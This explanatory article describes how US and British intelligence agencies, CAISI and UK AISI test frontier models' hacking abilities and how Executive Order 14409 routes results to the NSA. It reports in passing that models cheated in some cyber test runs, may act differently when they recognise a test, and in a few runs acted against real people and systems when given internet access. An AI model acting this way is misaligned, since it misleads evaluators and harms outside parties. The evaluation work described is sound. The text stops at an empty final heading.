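# How intelligence agencies use assessments of AI capabilities in national security decisions

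## Intelligence agencies, AI evaluators and the decisions between them

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states and other possible threats, much of it in secret, and turn it into reports for government decision-makers. Some also defend the government's own networks or carry out operations abroad. In recent years, US and British agencies have begun to deal with a new kind of document, the capability assessment, which is a reasoned statement, based on tests, of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. The assessments discussed here cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the capability that matters most here is hacking.

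The evaluator is whoever runs the tests, which may be the company that built the model, a government institute, an intelligence agency or an independent body. Much of what happens between the test and the decision is secret. Outsiders learn about it from official documents, journalists with unnamed sources, and inference, and these differ in reliability.

### From information to decision

Practitioners describe intelligence work as a cycle. Its stages are tasking, collection, processing, exploitation, analysis and dissemination, according to *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of NSCAI, a commission that Congress set up to study AI and national security. A government official asks a question, such as whether a hostile state could use AI models to shut down a port. Collectors gather raw material such as intercepted messages, reports from human sources,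 satellite pictures and published research. Specialists decrypt, translate and sort it. Analysts then work out what it means and how sure they can be. The finished report goes to the official, whose next question starts the cycle again.

A capability assessment usually enters this cycle as raw material. If an evaluator finds that a model can break into a small company's network without help, analysts still need to know whether a particular foreign group has the model, whether the group wants to attack ports, and whether port networks resemble the one in the test. They have to combine the test result with quite different kinds of evidence before they can answer the question about the port.

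If the analysts conclude that a hostile state will probably have such a model within a year, a minister must still decide whether to pay for better defences, restrict exports, warn port operators or accept the risk. By convention, analysts inform this decision but do not make it. It depends on money, law, alliances and politics, and analysts have no special knowledge of what a country should be willing to give up. An analyst who wants a particular policy also has a motive to slant the evidence in its favour.

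### The American and British bodies

In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence heads the group of intelligence agencies, oversees its budget programme and serves as the president's principal intelligence adviser, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also influences which tools the agencies use. In March 2026 it was writing a policy framework to speed up their adoption of AI for cybersecurity, as Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* reported.

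Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, became Director on 3 August 2026. Two months later President Trump also put him in charge of a new White House task force on AI policy, the "Super Intelligence Force". This stretches the convention about advice and decision considerably, because he now both tells the president what AI systems and foreign rivals can do and leads the group that works out what the government's policy should be. He had already taken a side on at least one such policy question, arguing against a pause in AI development in a television interview in September (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), its focus is using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

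The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the defence department, has two missions. It gathers signals intelligence by collecting foreign communications and other electronic signals, including by breaking into foreign networks. It also handles cyber defence, above all of the "national security systems" that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, carries out covert operations and analyses material from every kind of source. The CIA probably reads capability assessments, but the main public order on frontier models does not name it.

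Two other bodies work on cyber defence but are not spy agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects the civilian side of the federal government and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water utilities. It can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. The National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and tries to coordinate the departments.

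The civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. When CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that tests can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

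Britain divides the work in a similar way. The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), its signals intelligence agency, handles both attack and defence, as NSA does. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defends British networks and advises the public and business. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the government's science and technology department rather than GCHQ, tests AI models. Britain and the United States share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance.

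### "Super intelligence" in official documents

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so later American government documents may use the new terms for the same technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his reason: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers. It does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or presidential orders.

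The order defines "SI" using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until the president or Congress adopts another, and the White House science adviser had 60 days to propose one. In a federal document of this period, "SI" therefore means AI of any strength. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in nearly everything.

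Renamings followed quickly. The day after the order, NIST edited its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it had first put online nine years earlier. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name since it was founded as the US AI Safety Institute. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports this new name and also mentions NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, evidently the AI Security Center that NSA set up in 2023. By 24 November CAISSI was asking for public comment on a draft, under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" means how much better an actor does with a model than with what they already had. Most of the centre's published work carries the name CAISI, which is still more convenient.

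### One flaw, two uses

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. If the recorded text contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would fetch code from an address in that text and run it. Anyone who could get a line into the record, for instance by typing it into a login box, might be able to take over the machine. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites the Log4j flaw as the kind that can endanger millions of systems overnight.

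Log4j's maintainers and its attackers both needed to know which part of the code was at fault and what input would trigger the flaw. The maintainers used that knowledge to write a patch, a corrected version of the code, while the attackers used it to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break into a system. An AI model that can find such flaws is useful to both groups, so finding them is a dual-use cyber capability. A test can measure this skill, but the score will be the same whether the model's next user is a hospital's security engineer or a foreign intelligence officer.

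Defenders have more work left afterwards than attackers do. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine worth entering, while defenders have to install the patch everywhere, and some cannot easily switch their systems off to do it. IAPS cites a survey of organisations that run industrial control equipment, in which only 15 per cent applied patches monthly or more often. It also reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The last figure probably exaggerates the fall, because it cannot yet include flaws disclosed in April 2026 that are exploited a year later. Even so, the trend leaves organisations that patch every quarter more exposed.

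An intelligence agency faces a further choice when it finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. It can tell the software's maker, which makes everyone a little safer, including the agency's targets, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves its own side exposed too. According to IAPS, China channels newly found flaws to the state, which reports some to developers and keeps others for offensive operations. NSA and GCHQ both spy and protect their own side's systems, so they have reasons to want either outcome. They would face this choice far more often with a model that finds flaws in bulk.

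### The arrival of Mythos Preview

For years, intelligence agencies' use of AI capability assessments was discussed mostly in policy papers. The 2021 commission, for example, urged the agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and treated AI chiefly as an aid to their own analysts. Then on 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted it to selected organisations. Eight weeks later a presidential order gave NSA, CISA and other bodies 30- and 60-day deadlines for dealing with such models, and using these assessments became part of their ordinary work.

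### Reader, commissioner, tester, user

An intelligence agency can have four roles in relation to a capability assessment. It can read someone else's results and work out what they mean for its own questions. It can decide what needs testing and commission the work. It can test the model itself, which lets it use secret targets and techniques that it would never show to an outside evaluator. It can also use the tested model for defence, analysis or espionage.

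NSA can hold all four at once, and Mythos Preview is the best example, although the evidence is uneven. It is a safe inference that NSA read the early assessments, since Anthropic and UK AISI both published results and the agency's specialists are unlikely to have ignored them.

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), requires NSA and other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA Director then determines which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose capabilities pass a classified threshold.

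The order does not specify who will run the tests. NSA is the obvious candidate, given its expertise and its control over the result, but that too is inference. The government had already done some hands-on testing by then, if a US official's account is right. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) reports the official's description of a red-team exercise, a mock attack by friendly testers. The model found weaknesses in classified systems, which it is part of NSA's job to defend.

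Press coverage is the only source on the NSA's own use of AI. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that the agency was using the model for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

The combination helps because people who use a model every day learn things about it that a short test will miss. But it also gives NSA a stake in its own findings. Under the order's voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and NSA is among the agencies that stand to gain most from early access.

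### The decisions at stake

Governments use these assessments in five kinds of decision. The same result can support opposite decisions, because a model's skill at finding flaws is a reason both to buy it and to keep it from others.

- Patching and defence: officials decide which systems to fix first, and how fast, given what attackers with a similar model could find.
- Buying and using a model: an agency decides whether the model is good enough, and safe enough, to let loose on its own networks or on someone else's.
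- Restricting release or export: a government may ask or compel a developer to hold a model back from some customers or countries, though Executive Order 14409 itself authorises no compulsory licence.
- Warning the public: officials decide whether a danger is certain and urgent enough to announce, when the announcement may also alert attackers.
- Judging a rival: analysts estimate what another country's models can do and how soon they will match the best American ones, and ministers plan accordingly.

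Judging a rival is the most traditional intelligence task of the five, and the evaluator may not have access to the rival's model. In the spring of 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI, and calculated from this that China could have a model at the level of Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. But the seven-month estimate was for general ability. Applying it to hacking assumes that the gap is the same there, and a country that put its best people and computers on hacking alone might close it sooner.

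## What tests of AI hacking ability measure

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability with anything from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks. The closer a test is to a real attack, the more it costs to build and run, and the harder it is to tell why a model failed. Most evaluators therefore use more than one kind of test.

### Question sets

The cheapest test to run is an exam in which the model answers hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. UK AISI describes this as a common technique for quick assessments. The score is the percentage of correct answers, which is hard to interpret without human scores on the same exam. In UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests, people with doctorates or equivalent experience got 48 per cent right in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. The best models have since far surpassed them in biology.

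UK AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. Exams on hacking have a similar limit because they don't test whether a model can carry out its plan. A model may correctly describe how to break into a login system but get no further once its first attempt returns an unexpected error.

### Single hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the evaluator builds a small system with a weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model works as an agent, meaning a program called the scaffold passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and lets it try again. The model passes if it submits the right flag.

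UK AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that UK AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of these 70, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. UK AISI recorded that the best models managed apprentice tasks in 2023 and that no model completed an expert task before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks. If the full set also has only a few expert tasks, that percentage depends heavily on which ones were included.

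Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation. An important reason it is easier than a real target is that it always has a solution, so a model can keep looking, whereas a real attacker may spend a week on a system with no usable flaw. No defender is watching either, so a clumsy attempt wastes only computing time.

### Flaws in real software

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flaw and has to write an exploit for it. It earns credit first for making the program crash, then for reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, and finally for running code of the attacker's choice. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and UK AISI used it to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it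 for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company, had a perfect score on ExploitBench. Descriptions of old flaws and their fixes are public, so the answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem that evaluators call contamination. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still took over V8 far more often than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result suggests that memory alone cannot explain the perfect score.

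Finding an unknown flaw is harder than exploiting a known one. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments, measures the ability to find unknown flaws with a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. The model gets current software or hardware, with no planted flaw, and a goal that a program can check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular predicts how difficult each challenge will be, and the predictions are evidently rough, because Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and only 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones.

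Exploiting one piece of software may not be enough to break into a system. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the layer that confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Models also seem able to become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. In Irregular's smaller tests of single skills, Astra scored 100 per cent on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

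UK AISI's engineers have also had several frontier models look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform, and each model found some worth fixing. Such tests help the system's owner, but they don't produce a score that can be compared with results elsewhere.

### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, called subnets. Its builders arranged weaknesses in a chain of 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out how a real attacker might first get in, such as by using a stolen password or deceptive email.

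The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns whether it has reached the final goal but gets no signal of partial progress. UK AISI then counts how many steps the model completed and how many attempts reached the end.

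In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16. UK AISI then received a later saved version of Mythos Preview. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. CAISI reported that by late July four publicly released models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

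| Model on "The Last Ones" | Attempts completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best public model by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The range has no human defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

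Another drawback of testing a chain of steps is that an early failure hides what the model could have done later. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes UK AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems, so its failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

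### What ten attempts can establish

If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, its underlying success rate need not be 30 per cent. It may have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success share *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

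For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, it is 0.57 ± 0.26, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The two intervals overlap widely. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 in about 37 per cent of cases.

A reader may conclude that both checkpoints can complete the range, since a single genuine success proves it. The later one is probably better, judging partly by its success on "Cooling Tower", but the two scores alone would not justify calling it twice as good. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint both scored 3 in 10, but that does not show that they are equally capable. The sceptics discussed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had a better argument, because they compared the two models on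 several benchmarks.

More attempts would narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100, it would run from about 22 to 40 per cent. But it would still reflect only chance variation between attempts on this one network, so even a thousand attempts on "The Last Ones" would not give the success rate against a bank.

A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, ten attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 11 per cent, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still 69 per cent. Repeated attempts are also cheap, since UK AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. The probabilities above do not hold against a live defender, who can notice the second attempt and prevent the third. The most important thing missing from these scores is therefore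 probably any penalty for failed attempts.

### Zero Energy, a harder range

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a range with stronger defences and no planted route through it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review the design. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection software on the machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model starts with a computer on the network but no login details, and has to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research section.

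Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Small samples matter much less here, because even the lower end of the Wilson interval for 12 of 12 is a success rate of about 76 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

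Even so, Zero Energy was easier than its builders intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The automatic protection software ran, but nobody was there to respond to it. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said they did not show "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

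### Trials of people with and without a model

All these tests have the model work alone. To measure uplift, an evaluator would recruit people of similar skill, give half the model and set everyone the same target. The score would be the difference between the two groups in success rate or time taken. This comes closest to what an agency wants to know about a hostile group that already has hackers.

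No public trial of this kind appears to exist for hacking. Help Net Security notes that UK AISI did not measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker. In November 2026, the American testing body was still consulting on how to evaluate uplift. Results from models working alone are a poor substitute because they can understate or overstate the danger. UK AISI expects that a person steering the agent could do better than the agent alone, but a skilled group may gain little from a model that does what its members already do well.

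A trial would also have limitations. Volunteers in a laboratory do not risk arrest, and nobody will be trying to catch them unless the organisers hire defenders. Recruiting enough people also takes time, and developers may have released a better model by the time the results are ready.

### How the settings change a score

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by adjusting its tools, prompts, computing budget and other settings. The computing budget alone can change the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish the range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported that none of the models could finish it.

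UK AISI and Irregular found in March 2026 that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 per cent of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. A government that restricts models scoring above 20 per cent would then clear this model if it were tested at the smaller budget and restrict it if it were tested at the larger one.

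Evaluators can look for the point at which extra tokens stop helping, but models can level off for different reasons. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models tested on "The Last Ones" both levelled off within the token budget. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, the later Mythos checkpoint, had little left to gain. In five tests on subjects other than hacking, they also found that letting models submit an answer more than once raised success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points.

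Faulty tools can lower a score as well. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI examined 6,390 records of what models did during tests and found refusals by the models and faults in the tools. Internet access also matters, since real attackers have it. UK AISI used to allow it in some cyber tests, until agents in a few runs acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which may have made the task harder.

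Of the test settings, outsiders most easily misunderstand safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and separate software that blocks them. CAISI and UK AISI test American models with many of these protections disabled. The scores therefore measure what someone with unrestricted access could do, such as the developer, a trusted customer or a thief who has stolen the model, not what a member of the public could do with the version on sale. The difference is much smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can often remove the safeguards themselves. In the joint tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

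Cheating can make a model's score too high. Models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of UK AISI's cyber test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions findings of this kind among the limitations of its safety evaluations.

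### How fast the scores are rising

To track progress, UK AISI estimates how long each of its puzzles would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of them and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate its "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI fits a curve to the best models' horizons, ordered by release date, to calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

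In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. UK AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

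The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement makes the direction of the trend more credible, but both groups use the same basic method and share its weaknesses.

One limitation of hacking tests is a shortage of long tasks. UK AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI keeps this limit low so that old and new results remain comparable. Without it, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published trend therefore describes models with a small fraction of the tokens that a determined attacker could afford. According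 to UK AISI, a limit of 50 million tokens raises the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 and makes the trend over the past year about 60 per cent steeper. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set as of May took 12 hours, so the figure seems to be an extrapolation beyond anything the models had attempted.

### Why tests wear out

Once the best models pass nearly everything in a test, it can no longer separate them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents, with extra training and human expertise, had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so Slater has an interest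 in making its agents look impressive and public tests look inadequate. UK AISI, which sells no such product, has had a similar experience with private tests.

Building a good range takes months, and developers now release stronger models at about the same pace. Engadget reports that UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction failed within the year. A range's difficulty is hard to judge in advance, and a range with a single goal can go from impossible to routine in one generation of models, as Zero Energy did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Public tests also become less useful through contamination. Keeping tasks secret protects against contamination but not against stronger models, so the classified American benchmark will also need regular replacement.

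A test that models always pass can still show differences between them if the evaluator records more than success and failure. Both Astra models have perfect records on Zero Energy, but the typical successful run cost $429 with the older model and $168 with the newer one. Slater wants new tests to measure effort and cost over longer attacks, in networks that resemble real ones. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges and, in the next version of Zero Energy, to start models both inside and outside the network.

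## How test results reach the agencies

An intelligence agency can learn what an AI model can do by reading a published test report, receiving a private briefing, taking part in a test or running its own. For closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, all four depend largely on the developer's cooperation, because no US federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing. An agency can test open-weight models without that cooperation because anyone can download them.

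### Published reports and private briefings

When a large American developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's capabilities, safeguards and test results. The developer chooses which tests to include and how to describe them. The card is public, so analysts at NSA and in Beijing can both read it on the day it appears. Because it normally comes out with the model, it gives an agency no advance warning.

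System cards also include some findings from outside evaluators. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work, but the evidence is weak because CAISI may have given its findings to the companies or to other agencies without public credit.

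Private disclosure matters most for details that would help an attacker, such as a zero-day that a model has found. Little is public about such briefings. Around the time of the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model and met with the company and administration officials. It is unknown what, if anything, he passed on to the intelligence agencies. No public rule seems to cover how officials must protect what they learn in such meetings, so the protection presumably comes from confidentiality agreements with each company.

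### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's voluntary agreements let the government test a model directly instead of relying on the developer's account of it. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. These two agreements did not provide for public reports on the testing, and they left out some frontier developers. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added some of the missing developers.

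CAISI's staff often test the model and give the developer feedback before release, so the company can fix problems first.

Other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Commerce Department announced it in November 2024, and CAISI's predecessor chaired it. Its first members included NSA, CISA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is meant to pool knowledge that a small civilian office lacks. For instance, a nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about warhead design is correct, which most AI researchers don't have the clearance to know.

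The taskforce is probably the most direct documented route from civilian testing to an intelligence agency, because NSA is a member and does not have to wait for a report. How it works in practice is mostly secret. Neither its results nor the list of models it has tested appears to be public. Presumably, an agency that brings a secret test to a joint exercise keeps the detailed results and gives the developer only a summary.

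CAISI does this work with little money. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI also cannot require anyone to use its findings. In its account of the June restrictions, Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on the government's decision.

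### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 ordered a second process, centred on the NSA. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the defence department (acting through the NSA Director) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build it. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

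The departments' first task was a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that gives different models comparable scores. Keeping it secret helps keep the tests out of models' training data and stops foreign governments from learning which attacks the United States fears most. But developers can't reproduce their own scores. The order allows the departments to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it gives nobody a right to see them.

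The departments then had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order gives no number and does not describe the skills that would qualify. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

The NSA Director makes the decision. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department, but he does not need their agreement. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous because it gives him "such a determination" directly after a sentence about determining the threshold. He may therefore set the threshold, decide which models meet it, or do both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes this to mean that he decides which systems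 meet the threshold, which is the usual reading.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model early. The 30 days therefore run up to the limited release, not the public one. If a company plans to give a model to some banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public gets the model. Many summaries suggest a later start. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, for example, describes the period only as 30 days before release, which in this case could mean November.

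An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days instead of 30. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests many times, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range took about 15 hours. But that range took five months to build, so even 90 days would be too short to build a new test. The agencies therefore need to have hard enough tests ready before the model arrives.

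The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use may be the most important for NSA, because without them the agency could spend the 30 days using the model for espionage as well as testing it. The order leaves the terms to the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

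The government and the developer can then choose the trusted partners together, so the government can influence which of the developer's customers get access first. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order has no procedure for resolving a disagreement over a particular partner. A separate section directs CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

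The section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can ignore the process without breaking the order. But officials keep the powers they hold under other laws, such as the export controls behind the June restrictions.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Another gap is that the order does not name the Director of National Intelligence or require NSA to send its results to the analysts who judge foreign threats.

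### The June memorandum

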